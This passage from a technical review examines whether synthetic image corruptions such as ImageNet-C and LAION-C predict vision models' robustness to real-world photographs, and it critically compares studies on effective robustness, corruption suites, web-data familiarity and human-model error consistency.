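| Flat filters | Rough appearance only | Complete | Very low | Exact |
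| 3D corruptions | Effects vary with distance | Complete, including viewpoint in scanned rooms | Low, but needs distances | Exact, unless the viewpoint changes |
| Lens kernels | Realistic blur shapes and colour fringes | Complete, one aberration at a time | Low | Exact |
| Photographs of screens or prints | Real sensor and processing, flat subject | Light and camera settings | A camera, a dark room and days of shooting | The original file, though the screen or print adds its own changes |
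| Pairs of photographs of a real scene | Everything in the scene | Limited | High for each scene | A second photograph, often imperfect |

Better simulation takes little computing time. Kar and colleagues needed 0.87 seconds to refocus a batch of 128 pictures, compared with 0.54 seconds for flat defocus blur. Müller and colleagues made their million pictures in about two hours on a desktop computer. In ImageNet-ES, which used a real camera, the one-second pauses between manual settings alone add up to about 50 hours.

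Pairs of real photographs can differ in more than the flaw being tested. Lee and colleagues examined blur datasets made by photographing each scene twice, with a small aperture for the sharp picture and a large one for the blurred picture. People and leaves had moved between the shots, the change of aperture had altered brightness and colour, and some of the "sharp" pictures were slightly out of focus. As a result, a restored picture that was visibly sharper could score lower than a blurrier one.

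A classification test needs only the right label, so small shifts between two photographs matter less. But if the brightness changes along with the blur, the tester can't tell which caused a mistake. A practical compromise is to run the full test in simulation and photograph a few dozen scenes with the actual camera, to check that the same models fail in the same conditions.

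## Do corruption scores predict accuracy on new photographs?

If corruption scores predicted accuracy on new photographs, testers could skip much of the slow work with real cameras. The two tend to rise together, but largely because a more accurate model does better on almost every test. It is less clear whether a corruption score improves the prediction when testers already know a model's accuracy on ordinary images.

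### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues compared the accuracy of 78 ordinary ImageNet models on the original test set with their accuracy on ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by the original procedure. A simple curve relating the two accuracies accounted for almost all the variation (r² = 1.00 after rounding). A developer who raises accuracy on ImageNet can therefore expect better results on ImageNetV2 without doing anything about robustness.

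Effective robustness is the accuracy that remains after subtracting this expected part:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on ordinary images, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted images, and β is the prediction from the ordinary models. Taori and colleagues calculate β in three steps:

1. Convert each ordinary model's two accuracies to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives more weight to a point gained near 0% or 100%.
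2. Fit a straight line to the results.
3. Convert the line's predictions back to accuracies.

The table below lists the two models from their earlier example as A and B. It uses an invented baseline in which the odds of a correct answer on the new images are a third of the odds on ordinary ones. An accuracy of 90% on ordinary images means odds of 9 to 1, which fall to 3 to 1, or 75%, on the new ones. An accuracy of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which fall to 4 to 3, or 57.1%.

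| | Ordinary images | New images | Prediction | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 75% | 57.1% | +17.9 points |
| Model B | 90% | 76% | 75.0% | +1.0 point |

Model A is far more robust than its ordinary accuracy would suggest, but it still gets fewer of the new images right. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure for treatments that are meant to improve robustness. Relative robustness is the treated model's accuracy on the new images minus the untreated model's:

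τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

If A were a treated version of B, its relative robustness would be −1 point, and the treatment would not be worth using for these images.

*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), a study of vision transformers, uses "effective robustness" for the ratio acc₂/acc₁ and notes that this differs from the earlier definition. The ratio doesn't remove the effect of ordinary accuracy. On the invented baseline, a model with 50% accuracy on ordinary images should get 25% on the new ones, and a model with 90% should get 75%. Both would have an effective robustness of zero by subtraction, but their ratios would be 0.50 and 0.83.

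### 204 models and seven natural shifts

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, including corruptions, adversarial perturbations and seven natural shifts. Of these models, 86 had some treatment for robustness, such as adversarial training or special augmentation.

| Natural shift | What differs from the ordinary test |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs from a repeat of the original procedure |
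| ObjectNet | Unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints |
| Video stills (two sets) | Single frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, in 30 and 24 broad classes |
| Worst video frames (two sets) | The model must get a frame and up to 20 similar neighbours all right |
| ImageNet-A | Web photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong |

Some versions of ResNet-50 show how little a better corruption score can mean for ImageNetV2:

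| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Average accuracy on corruptions | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 42.1% | −0.4 points |
| With changed brightness | 75.3% | 43.9% | −0.3 points |
| With Gaussian noise | 73.0% | 45.6% | +0.2 points |
| With AugMix | 77.5% | 50.8% | −0.5 points |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.1 points |

DeepAugment and AugMix together added 16 points on the corruptions and almost nothing on ImageNetV2.

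Taori and colleagues calculated effective robustness to each corruption and each natural shift for the whole collection, then correlated the results, leaving out the ordinary models. The table below shows some of their figures. The video columns use ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and the single corruptions use the published JPEG files unless marked "in memory".

| Corruption | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Video stills | Worst frames | ImageNet-A |
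|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Impulse noise, in memory | −0.06 | −0.10 | 0.35 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.64 | 0.04 |

For ImageNetV2, brightness was the best predictor among the corruptions and impulse noise the worst. Gaussian noise was nearly useless for predicting accuracy on both ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. The correlation of 0.56 for brightness accounts for only about 31% of the variation. It fell to 0.34 when the researchers applied the corruption in memory, so part of it may come from JPEG compression. The correlation also doesn't mean that brightness training helps, as the ResNet-50 table shows. Taori and colleagues concluded that robustness to synthetic changes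 was at most weakly predictive of robustness to natural ones.

The figures for ImageNetV2 may also be low because the models differed so little in effective robustness. Almost all of them were between −1.4 and +2.1 points, and the sampling error for one model on 10,000 photographs is nearly half a point. With such a small range, this noise pulls any correlation towards zero. But even a better predictor would be of limited use, since it could separate most models by only a point or two.

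More training data was the only treatment that helped on several natural shifts, and it didn't always help. The best of the large models lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, compared with an expected 8.6. However, a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million pictures had an effective robustness of −0.2 points.

The video stills are a partial exception to the weak results. Training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images raised its accuracy on YTBB-Robust by 6.3 points, and training on images with Gaussian noise raised it by 4.0. The frames come from YouTube, so many are probably compressed or blurred, which would make them more like corrupted pictures than anything in ImageNetV2 is. Taori and colleagues do not determine the cause, and the same training did not consistently improve accuracy on the other natural shifts.

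### Steadier on video, but less accurate

The strongest link between synthetic and natural robustness was on the worst video frames, where adversarially trained models did better than expected from their accuracy on the central frame of each group (acc₁).

| Frames | Effective robustness, all adversarially trained models | Effective robustness, ResNet-50 versions | Relative robustness, ResNet-50 versions |
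|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | +6.7 points | +4.3 points | −8.5 points |
| YTBB-Robust | +4.9 points | +3.9 points | −0.7 points |

On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, adversarial training made the ResNet-50s' answers more consistent from frame to frame, but more of those answers were wrong. The adversarially trained networks were 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than their counterparts without adversarial training. If the networks without it were close to the baseline, the loss of ordinary accuracy lowered worst-frame accuracy by about 12.8 points, and the greater consistency raised it by 4.3.

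The same group of models probably explains why Gaussian noise has a correlation of 0.71 with the worst frames and fog has −0.64. Adversarially trained networks tend to resist noise and do badly in fog, so if they are also steady on video, they will raise the correlation for noise and lower it for fog. The 0.71 is therefore weak evidence that Gaussian noise predicts video performance for other kinds of models.

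### Choosing corruptions that predict more

An average over many corruptions can predict badly because it contains the wrong ones. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, looked for selections that do better. They started with 40 corruptions and measured how much each pair overlaps, meaning how far training on one helps with the other:

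O = max{0, ½[(R₂(m₁) − R₂(s))/(R₂(m₂) − R₂(s)) + (R₁(m₂) − R₁(s))/(R₁(m₁) − R₁(s))]}

Network m₁ trains on corruption 1, m₂ trains on corruption 2, and s trains only on clean pictures. R₂(m₁) is the accuracy of m₁ under corruption 2 divided by its accuracy on clean pictures, and the other R terms are defined the same way. Suppose R₂ is 0.30 higher for m₂ than for s and 0.15 higher for m₁, which is half the gain. Suppose also that R₁ is 0.40 higher for m₁ than for s and 0.10 higher for m₂, which is a quarter of the gain. The overlap is then the average of 0.5 and 0.25, or 0.375.

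A clustering algorithm grouped the 40 corruptions into six categories by their patterns of overlap. Five categories have a recognisable theme: spatial changes, blur, lighting, fine-grained artefacts (including Gaussian noise) and colour. The sixth is a mixture. Laugros and colleagues then checked the categories on 21 other models. The accuracy losses caused by two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when both came from the same category and 0.10 when they came from different ones.

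They then tested three criteria for a suite: how many categories it covers, whether it takes equal numbers from each, and how many corruptions it has in total. For each design, they drew 1,000 random suites and measured how well the 21 models' losses on a suite correlated with their losses on five natural shifts. The two new shifts were ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings.

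| Suite | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 categories, 3 corruptions from each | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 6 categories, 1 from each | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 6 categories, 3 from each | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-P | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

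All three criteria improved the correlation. Covering six categories instead of two raised the average from 0.67 to 0.72 with the same number of corruptions, and tripling the number of corruptions raised it to 0.75. To test balance, Laugros and colleagues started with suites containing two corruptions from each category, then replaced some so that the categories were unevenly represented. The average correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68 for the most uneven suites.

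The new suites' advantage over ImageNet-C is less clear for new photographs. It comes from ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and the sketches, two of which consist largely of artworks and drawings. On ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, ImageNet-C predicted accuracy slightly or clearly better than the new suites did. Laugros and colleagues had no explanation for the ImageNetV2 result.

All these correlations are also much higher than those of Taori and colleagues, who found 0.25 between average corruption and ImageNetV2. This is probably mainly because Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy, without subtracting what ordinary accuracy predicts. They write that such comparisons need models with similar ordinary accuracy and that theirs meet this condition, but their list runs from ResNet-18 to a large ResNeXt trained on web pictures. Taori and colleagues measured accuracies of 70% and 84% for models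 of these two types, and 62% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 like the one on the list.

Comparisons between suites are safer than the absolute figures because every suite used the same models. But with only 21 models, a correlation of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.47 to 0.89. The three criteria are sensible, but showing that they add information beyond ordinary accuracy would require repeating the analysis with effective robustness.

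### Photographs in real bad weather

Neither study used photographs chosen for fog, darkness or a poor lens. Their natural shifts mostly change the objects, the viewpoint or the collection method. Resistance to noise doesn't obviously help a model recognise a chair lying on its side. Corruption scores could therefore correlate weakly with ObjectNet accuracy and still predict accuracy on degraded photographs, which is closer to what the tests are for.

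Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, using segmentation models, which label every pixel of a street scene. The models had all trained on Cityscapes, a set of driving pictures taken in ordinary weather. They applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to Cityscapes at severity 3 and compared the models' scores on these images with their scores on ACDC, a set of real driving pictures taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The score was the overlap between the predicted and true regions, averaged over classes.

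| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Scores on artificial frost predicted performance in real fog much better than scores on artificial fog did, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to what it predicts. Artificial fog may have been a poor predictor because the fog in ImageNet-C doesn't vary with distance, which matters a great deal on a road. The result for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes pictures lighter.

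Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that testers don't need to go out and collect pictures in bad conditions. This goes too far, because they did not control for accuracy on ordinary Cityscapes pictures, and their models range from the early UNet to much newer and better ones. The usual formula for removing a third variable from a correlation shows how much this could matter:

r′ = (r − ab)/√((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

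Here r is 0.76, and a and b are the correlations of ordinary accuracy with the synthetic score and with the real one. If a and b were both 0.5, r′ would be 0.68, and the corruption score would add a lot. If both were 0.85, r′ would be only about 0.13. The paper doesn't give a and b. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same strong correlation, but it uses the same two datasets and the same severity, so it provides little independent confirmation.

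### Which photographs will fail?

Corruptions can also help to predict which pictures a given model will get wrong. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, tested this with 44 classifiers and the photographs of screens and prints in ImageNet-ES and ImageNet-ES Diverse. Their aim was to find as many failures as possible when a tester can afford to rephotograph only some of the pictures:

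1. Make 18 corrupted versions of each original picture, using nine corruptions at severities 2 and 4.
2. Average the probability that the model gives to the correct class over these versions.
3. Among pictures that the model gets right when clean, photograph the 20% with the lowest averages.

The table shows the share of all failures found in that 20%. It covers the milder camera settings, meaning those where the models averaged at least 40% accuracy on a separate set of images.

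| How the tester ranks the pictures | Screen | Prints |
|---|---|---|
| Average over corrupted versions | 67% | 45% |
| Average over the same number of natural transformations | 60% | 37% |
| Confidence on the clean picture | 58% | 36% |
| At random (expected) | 20% | 20% |

Using corruption scores caught about nine percentage points more of the failures than using confidence on the uncorrupted pictures. The method caught fewer failures when Wei and colleagues gave each picture the score of another picture of the same class, so the scores reflect differences between individual pictures as well as between classes. This is good evidence that synthetic corruptions and real camera problems expose some of the same model weaknesses.

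A model with a better corruption score won't necessarily be more accurate on new photographs. Baek and colleagues found that DeepAugment and AugMix improved a ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-C but not its accuracy on the photographs in ImageNet-ES. A tester can use corruptions to decide which scenes to photograph, but may still need to compare models on the photographs themselves.

### Vision-language models break the pattern

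Most of the models in the 2020 and 2021 studies learned from labelled ImageNet pictures. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested 326 models, including newer ones. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues divided each model's accuracy on ImageNet-C by its clean accuracy, and did the same for five sets of unusual images: ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, pictures repainted in other styles, edge drawings and silhouettes. Each row below compares matched groups of models.

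| Change | Corruption ratio | Unusual-image ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers: ImageNet → a larger labelled dataset | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.69 |
| Labels only → self-supervised pretraining first | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.58 → 0.73 |
| Convolutional networks → transformers | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.54 → 0.62 |
| Standard models → vision-language models | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.56 → 1.00 |

Self-supervised pretraining means learning from images without labels. In the first three rows, the two ratios rise together. Vision-language models are about as robust to corruptions as standard models but far better on unusual images. This fits with Kim and colleagues' finding that CLIP is sensitive to Gaussian noise, which would lower its score on a corruption test but matter little for a clean sketch.

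The ratio of 1.00 exaggerates the gap a little, because the vision-language models were less accurate than the standard models on ordinary ImageNet pictures (74% against 81%). Multiplying each group's average ratio by its ImageNet accuracy gives roughly 74% accuracy on the unusual images for the vision-language models and 45% for the standard models. Some of these test sets also have fewer classes than ImageNet, which probably makes them easier and helps explain how a ratio can reach 1.

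Web training data may have included many sketches and paintings, as well as blurred and compressed pictures. Hesse and colleagues think this explains part of the vision-language models' advantage, but these models also did better than others with similarly large training sets. They took 14 of the top 15 places for accuracy on the unusual images. These images are not ordinary photographs, so the result doesn't show how the models would do in fog or at night.

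## Are standard corruptions still unfamiliar to models trained on web images?

Hendrycks and Dietterich designed ImageNet-C to test networks on corruptions missing from their training data. It was reasonable to assume these corruptions were missing when most networks were trained on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs. But a model trained on billions of web images has almost certainly seen noisy, blurred and badly compressed ones. A high ImageNet-C score could therefore mean that the model handles new kinds of corruption, or only that its training data included the ones being tested.

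### What a model has already seen

A large web dataset can contain many corrupted images even if corruption is rare. One version of LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, has about 2 billion of them. If 0.1% were noisy, that would be 2 million noisy images, more than the entire ImageNet training set. Mintun and colleagues found that a network can handle impulse noise even when very few of its training images contain it.

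Two studies of CLIP measured the effect of exposure by removing pictures from the training data. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed pictures that were more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's own training pictures are. The retrained models lost little accuracy and still generalized far better than comparable ImageNet models. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) used classifiers to pick out about 57 million natural photographs and 16 million renditions, such as drawings, from 200 million LAION pictures. It then compared CLIP trained only on the photographs with CLIP trained on an equally large mixed sample. The two models did about equally well on natural test pictures, but on most sets of renditions the photograph-only model reached only about 0.4 times the corrected accuracy of the other.

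The two results are compatible if a model needs some examples of a style but not near-copies of the test pictures. But neither study removed noisy or blurred pictures, so any estimate of how much exposure to them raises a corruption score is still a guess.

Exposure to corruptions also differs between models. *Bee* (2025) filters blurry and very low-resolution pictures out of its training corpus for vision-language models. A model trained on that corpus may still have seen blur, because such models usually start from a vision network already trained on web pictures. But exposure doesn't make a corruption harmless. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that, at severity 4, only Gaussian and shot noise consistently lowered CLIP's accuracy across several versions of the network.

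Asking a model to name a corruption is a poor test of whether the corruption is familiar to it. *Visual Data-Type Understanding Does Not Emerge from Scaling Vision-Language Models* (Udandarao, Burg et al., 2024) tested whether 39 models could pick the right description of how a picture of an animal had been altered, using 27 types of alteration. The models were reasonably good at identifying cartoons and sketches but struggled with added noise and rotation, and the largest models did worse than the smaller CLIP-type ones. A model can apparently learn to recognize objects despite noise without learning to name the noise, perhaps because web captions rarely mention it.

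### Six artificial distortions

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, tried to restore the unfamiliarity by inventing distortions that should be rare even on the web:

| Distortion | What it does | Level 1 → level 5 | What it is meant to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a small picture of similar colour | Tiles 4 → 28 pixels wide | Seeing the whole despite misleading parts |
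| Stickers | Scatters 16 × 16 pixel patches of other photographs | 100 → 1,200 patches | Seeing the whole despite misleading parts |
| Glitched | Shifts random blocks sideways, separates the colour channels and adds horizontal lines | 4 blocks, shifted by 8% of the width → 20 blocks, by 200% | Recognition without texture |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short, bent line segments | 224 → 60 columns | Recognition without texture |
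| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with squares, circles and stars | 150 → 1,000 shapes | Mentally completing a partly hidden object |
| Luminance checkerboard | Lightens and darkens alternate squares of a 14 × 14 grid | By 50 → by 150–255 steps | Adjusting to local lighting |

(The paper's text describes the mosaic setting as the number of tiles per side, but its table calls it tile size, which fits better with accuracy falling from level 1 to level 5.)

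The pictures in LAION-C come from the ImageNet validation set. Li and colleagues merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and tool, because people can't choose among 1,000 classes in a few seconds. They checked by hand that no picture fitted two of the 16. With 273 pictures per class, six distortions and five levels of each, LAION-C has 131,040 images, and random guessing is right 6.25% of the time.

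The evaluation covered 58 vision models, plus GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 48,000 of the images. For comparison, 19 students gave 11,400 answers in a darkened laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The students had practised on other distortions, so they had not seen the test distortions earlier in the experiment.

| | Average | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical lines | Stickers | Shapes | Checkerboard |
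|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 67.5% | 48.8% | 70.8% | 53.6% | 53.4% | 81.0% | 97.2% |
| ViT-H, pretrained on LAION-2B | 57.3% | 45.2% | 69.8% | 51.2% | 24.6% | 64.4% | 88.2% |
| BEiT-v2-L | 47.7% | 52.4% | 63.2% | 44.8% | 43.8% | 11.8% | 70.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 18.8% | 7.0% | 21.2% | 23.4% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 42.8% | 65.1% | 45.4% | 36.5% | 54.2% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% | 34.9% | 46.2% | 37.0% | 38.1% | 60.9% | 84.4% |
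| Best person | 55.2% | 58.0% | 78.7% | 55.3% | 35.7% | 40.4% | 63.4% |
| Average person | 47.0% | 50.8% | 71.0% | 43.6% | 29.1% | 34.3% | 53.1% |

EVA-G, ViT-H and BEiT-v2-L are large vision transformers. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are from 2024 and long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence of what current general-purpose models can do.

### Is LAION-C really less familiar?

Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is. First, they searched LAION-400M, a smaller version of the collection, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related ideas, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and digital damage. This is good evidence that ImageNet-C's corruptions are familiar, but they don't report a matching search for their own distortions. Photo mosaics and glitch art are established styles, and the code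 for LAION-C's glitched images follows a public program for making them, so LAION probably contains some of both, though probably seldom as strongly distorted as in LAION-C.

Li and colleagues also treat LAION-C's difficulty as evidence of its novelty. Most models scored near the top on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, while scores on LAION-C were lower and more spread out. But difficulty is a poor measure of novelty, and the argument is partly circular because they designed LAION-C to be hard. They chose its distortions after models handled simpler ones in early tests, and they set the top level so that either people or a mid-sized transformer could only guess.

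Their own results include an unfamiliar distortion that is easy. ViT-H scored 99.7% on the mildest checkerboard. Stickers, on the other hand, would be hard however many a model had seen. By Li and colleagues' estimate, they hide 92% of the object at level 5. (Simple geometry suggests even more, since 1,200 patches scattered at random should cover over 99% of a 224-pixel picture.)

Mintun and colleagues avoided this problem by making ImageNet-C̄ as hard as ImageNet-C for an ordinary network. A tester could similarly weaken LAION-C until a network trained only on ImageNet, to which both suites are new, scored the same on both. If web-trained models then scored lower on LAION-C, a likely reason would be that their training images included corruptions like ImageNet-C's.

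The remaining evidence is a distance. The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, compares two collections of pictures by the features a network computes for them. Here the network was a CLIP model. If the features have means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂,

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

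This is the most direct of the three comparisons, but FID also rises with the strength of a distortion, and LAION-C's distortions are very strong. Li and colleagues also don't report the FID between LAION and clean ImageNet images, which would show how much of the 40 comes from the choice of subjects rather than corruption.

A more basic objection is that FID compares whole collections, while exposure may depend on a few pictures, as Mintun and colleagues found for impulse noise. LAION could therefore contain many thousands of mosaics and the FID could still be 70. LAION-C is probably less familiar than ImageNet-C, if only because its pictures are so odd, but how much less can't be determined from these tests.

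The two suites also rank models fairly similarly. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.66, so the suites put about 83% of pairs in the same order. Li and colleagues say LAION-C separates models better, citing a standard deviation of about 27% across nine LAION-trained models, compared with about 10% on other tests. Most of that spread seems to come from the five levels. The average scores of the four LAION-trained models in their main results range from 36% to 57%, with a standard deviation of only about 10 points.

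### Practice on the test

A low score could also mean that the distortions leave nothing to recognise. To check, Li and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H on about 336,000 ImageNet training pictures with LAION-C's distortions:

| Distortion | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
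| Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| None (clean pictures) | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the strongest vertical lines from 19.4% to 90.0%, so most of the image information evidently survives that corruption. Accuracy reached only 47.7% on the strongest mosaics and 14.3% on the strongest stickers, so a perfect score is not a sensible target for those. The sticker and shape results need some caution because the paper's figures for single levels don't match the reported averages. For stickers, the single-level figures average 45% before fine-tuning and 61% after.

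These gains may be better evidence than the low scores that the corruptions were unfamiliar. A model that gains 42 points on vertical lines from fine-tuning had not learned to handle them before. The same experiment on ImageNet-C is missing. If fine-tuning a web-trained model on blur and noise added only a few points when its score could have risen by many more, that would support the claim that it had already trained on such images.

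### People and models

In the 2017 and 2018 comparisons, people were far better than networks at recognising noisy pictures. On LAION-C, the best models were about level with the best people on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, and far ahead of them on the other three distortions.

However, the 55.2% average for the "best person" combines the top scorers from different groups. Each student apparently saw only two of the six distortions, so about six people attempted each one. Each top score rests on about 300 answers, which gives a margin of error of five or six points. The gap on mosaics (58.0% for the best person, 53.6% for the best model) is within that margin, while the gap on shapes (40.4% and 81.0%) is much larger.

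It is less clear whether the models are better at recognising hidden objects. Li and colleagues suspect that some transformers rely on the background visible between the stickers, for example using a patch of water to identify a fish. This gives a correct answer without recognising the object, but it would fail for a fish on a plate. GPT-4o instead tended to wrongly name something shown on the stickers.

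They also suggest that models handle hidden objects well because of masked image modelling, which trains a network to fill in missing parts of pictures. This can't be the whole explanation, because EVA-G and BEiT-v2-L were both trained that way, yet one scored 81.0% and the other 11.8% on images overlaid with geometric shapes.

### Do they make the same mistakes?

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on different pictures. Error consistency measures how far their mistakes coincide. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy: quantifying trial-by-trial behaviour of CNNs and humans by measuring error consistency*, start from the share of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong, and compare it with the share expected by chance:

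κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person gets 50% of the pictures right and a model gets 80% right. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% of pictures. If the model is instead right on every picture the person gets right, they agree on 70%, because both are right on 50% and both are wrong on 20%. Then κ is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4, the highest value these two accuracies allow.

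Klein, Meven and colleagues warn about this limit in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025). (Klein also worked on LAION-C.) They show that when the person is right half the time, a model would get a κ of 0.4, for example, if it copied the person's result, right or wrong, on 40% of the pictures and answered independently on the rest.

On LAION-C, κ between models and people ranged from about 0 to 0.4 in Li and colleagues' main text and from 0.15 to 0.45 in their appendix. They conclude that the models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. The figures are low but hard to interpret for three reasons.

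Differences in accuracy limit how high κ can be. The average person got 34.3% of the pictures with shapes right and EVA-G got 81.0%, so κ for that distortion could not exceed 0.22 even if EVA-G got every picture right that people did.

Mixing easy and hard levels raises κ. If a person and a model both score 90% on an easy level and 10% on a hard one, and their mistakes within each level are unrelated, κ over the combined pictures is 0.64. Li and colleagues appear to have combined the levels, so part of the agreement they found may only reflect that level 5 is hard for both people and models.

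LAION-C also has no human benchmark for consistency, because each picture was shown to only one person and nobody can calculate how consistent people are with each other. Earlier data allows that comparison. Klein and colleagues reanalysed the answers of people and 52 models on 17 kinds of altered pictures, and confirmed the main result that people agreed with each other more than models agreed with people. But the differences between models were mostly too small to trust. With 400 answers, the 95% confidence interval for κ is about 0.2 wide, and they recommend at least 1,000 answers and an accuracy of around 75%.

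In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models, including much newer ones, on silhouettes, which keep an object's outline and remove everything inside it. They compared the models with earlier answers from ten people. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the people, but only four of those were as consistent with people as people were with one another, led by Claude Opus 4.6. The other 30 typically reached 78% of that level. The test used only 80 pictures, so the exact count of four is uncertain, but the result is evidence that a model can be more accurate than people and about as consistent with them as they are with each other. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't have to come from less human-like mistakes.

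### Realism or novelty

Corruptions that are common in everyday images are also common on the web, so models trained on web images have likely seen them. Testing on these corruptions can measure everyday reliability, but it is a poor test of generalization to unfamiliar corruptions.

Familiar corruptions are still worth testing if the question is reliability. *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (2020) examined photographs taken by blind people and found quality flaws in about half of them. The content was unrecognisable in 14.8% of the photographs, and these most often had blur or bad framing. A blind person who asks an app what is in a photograph needs it to cope with blur, whether the model generalized to blur or saw it in training. A good score on realistic blur is evidence of reliability for that use, although simulated blur may not match real blur closely, but it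 isn't evidence of reliability under other kinds of corruption.

The argument for testing on artificial distortions is that deployed models meet inputs nobody planned for. A tester can't list those inputs in advance but can check how a model responds to something strange, and Li and colleagues offer LAION-C as a stand-in for them. But results on LAION-C may not generalize to other strange images, because robustness often carries over poorly between dissimilar corruptions. If each corruption counts as one test example, as Mintun and colleagues suggest, LAION-C has only six. BEiT-v2-L scores 43.8% on stickers and 11.8% on shapes, so performance on one kind of clutter can be a poor guide to performance on another.

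New distortions also become familiar. LAION-C is free to download, and Li and colleagues ask others not to train on it except for analysis, but they can't enforce that. Models can also become familiar with the distortions during the test. In *Back to Source*, Yang, Chen and Huang (2026) use LAION-C to study test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts itself using the unlabelled test pictures as they arrive. After a few batches of mosaics, the model is no longer new to them. A good score then shows that the model adapts quickly, which is useful but different from handling a distortion it has never seen. They also used level 3 because the distortions are so difficult, so their results aren't comparable with averages over all five levels.

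The conflict comes from not controlling the training data. A developer could train one model on ordinary web pictures and another on the same number of pictures with the blurred ones removed, then test both on realistic blur. The difference between their results would show how much exposure to blur had contributed. The CLIP study that removed drawings did this for style. Doing it for blur would need a reliable detector of blurred pictures and enough computing power to train a large model twice. Even a small share of blurred pictures that the detector missed might spoil the comparison.

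## How do corruptions affect models that answer questions or control robots?

A classifier uses only the picture, but a vision-language model also gets the question and often a list of possible answers, so it can answer correctly even when it can barely recognize what is in the picture. This hardly mattered in LAION-C's tests of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, because every picture had the same 16 possible answers, but it matters a lot with ordinary questions. Robot control adds another complication because each action changes the next camera image.

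### What the picture adds

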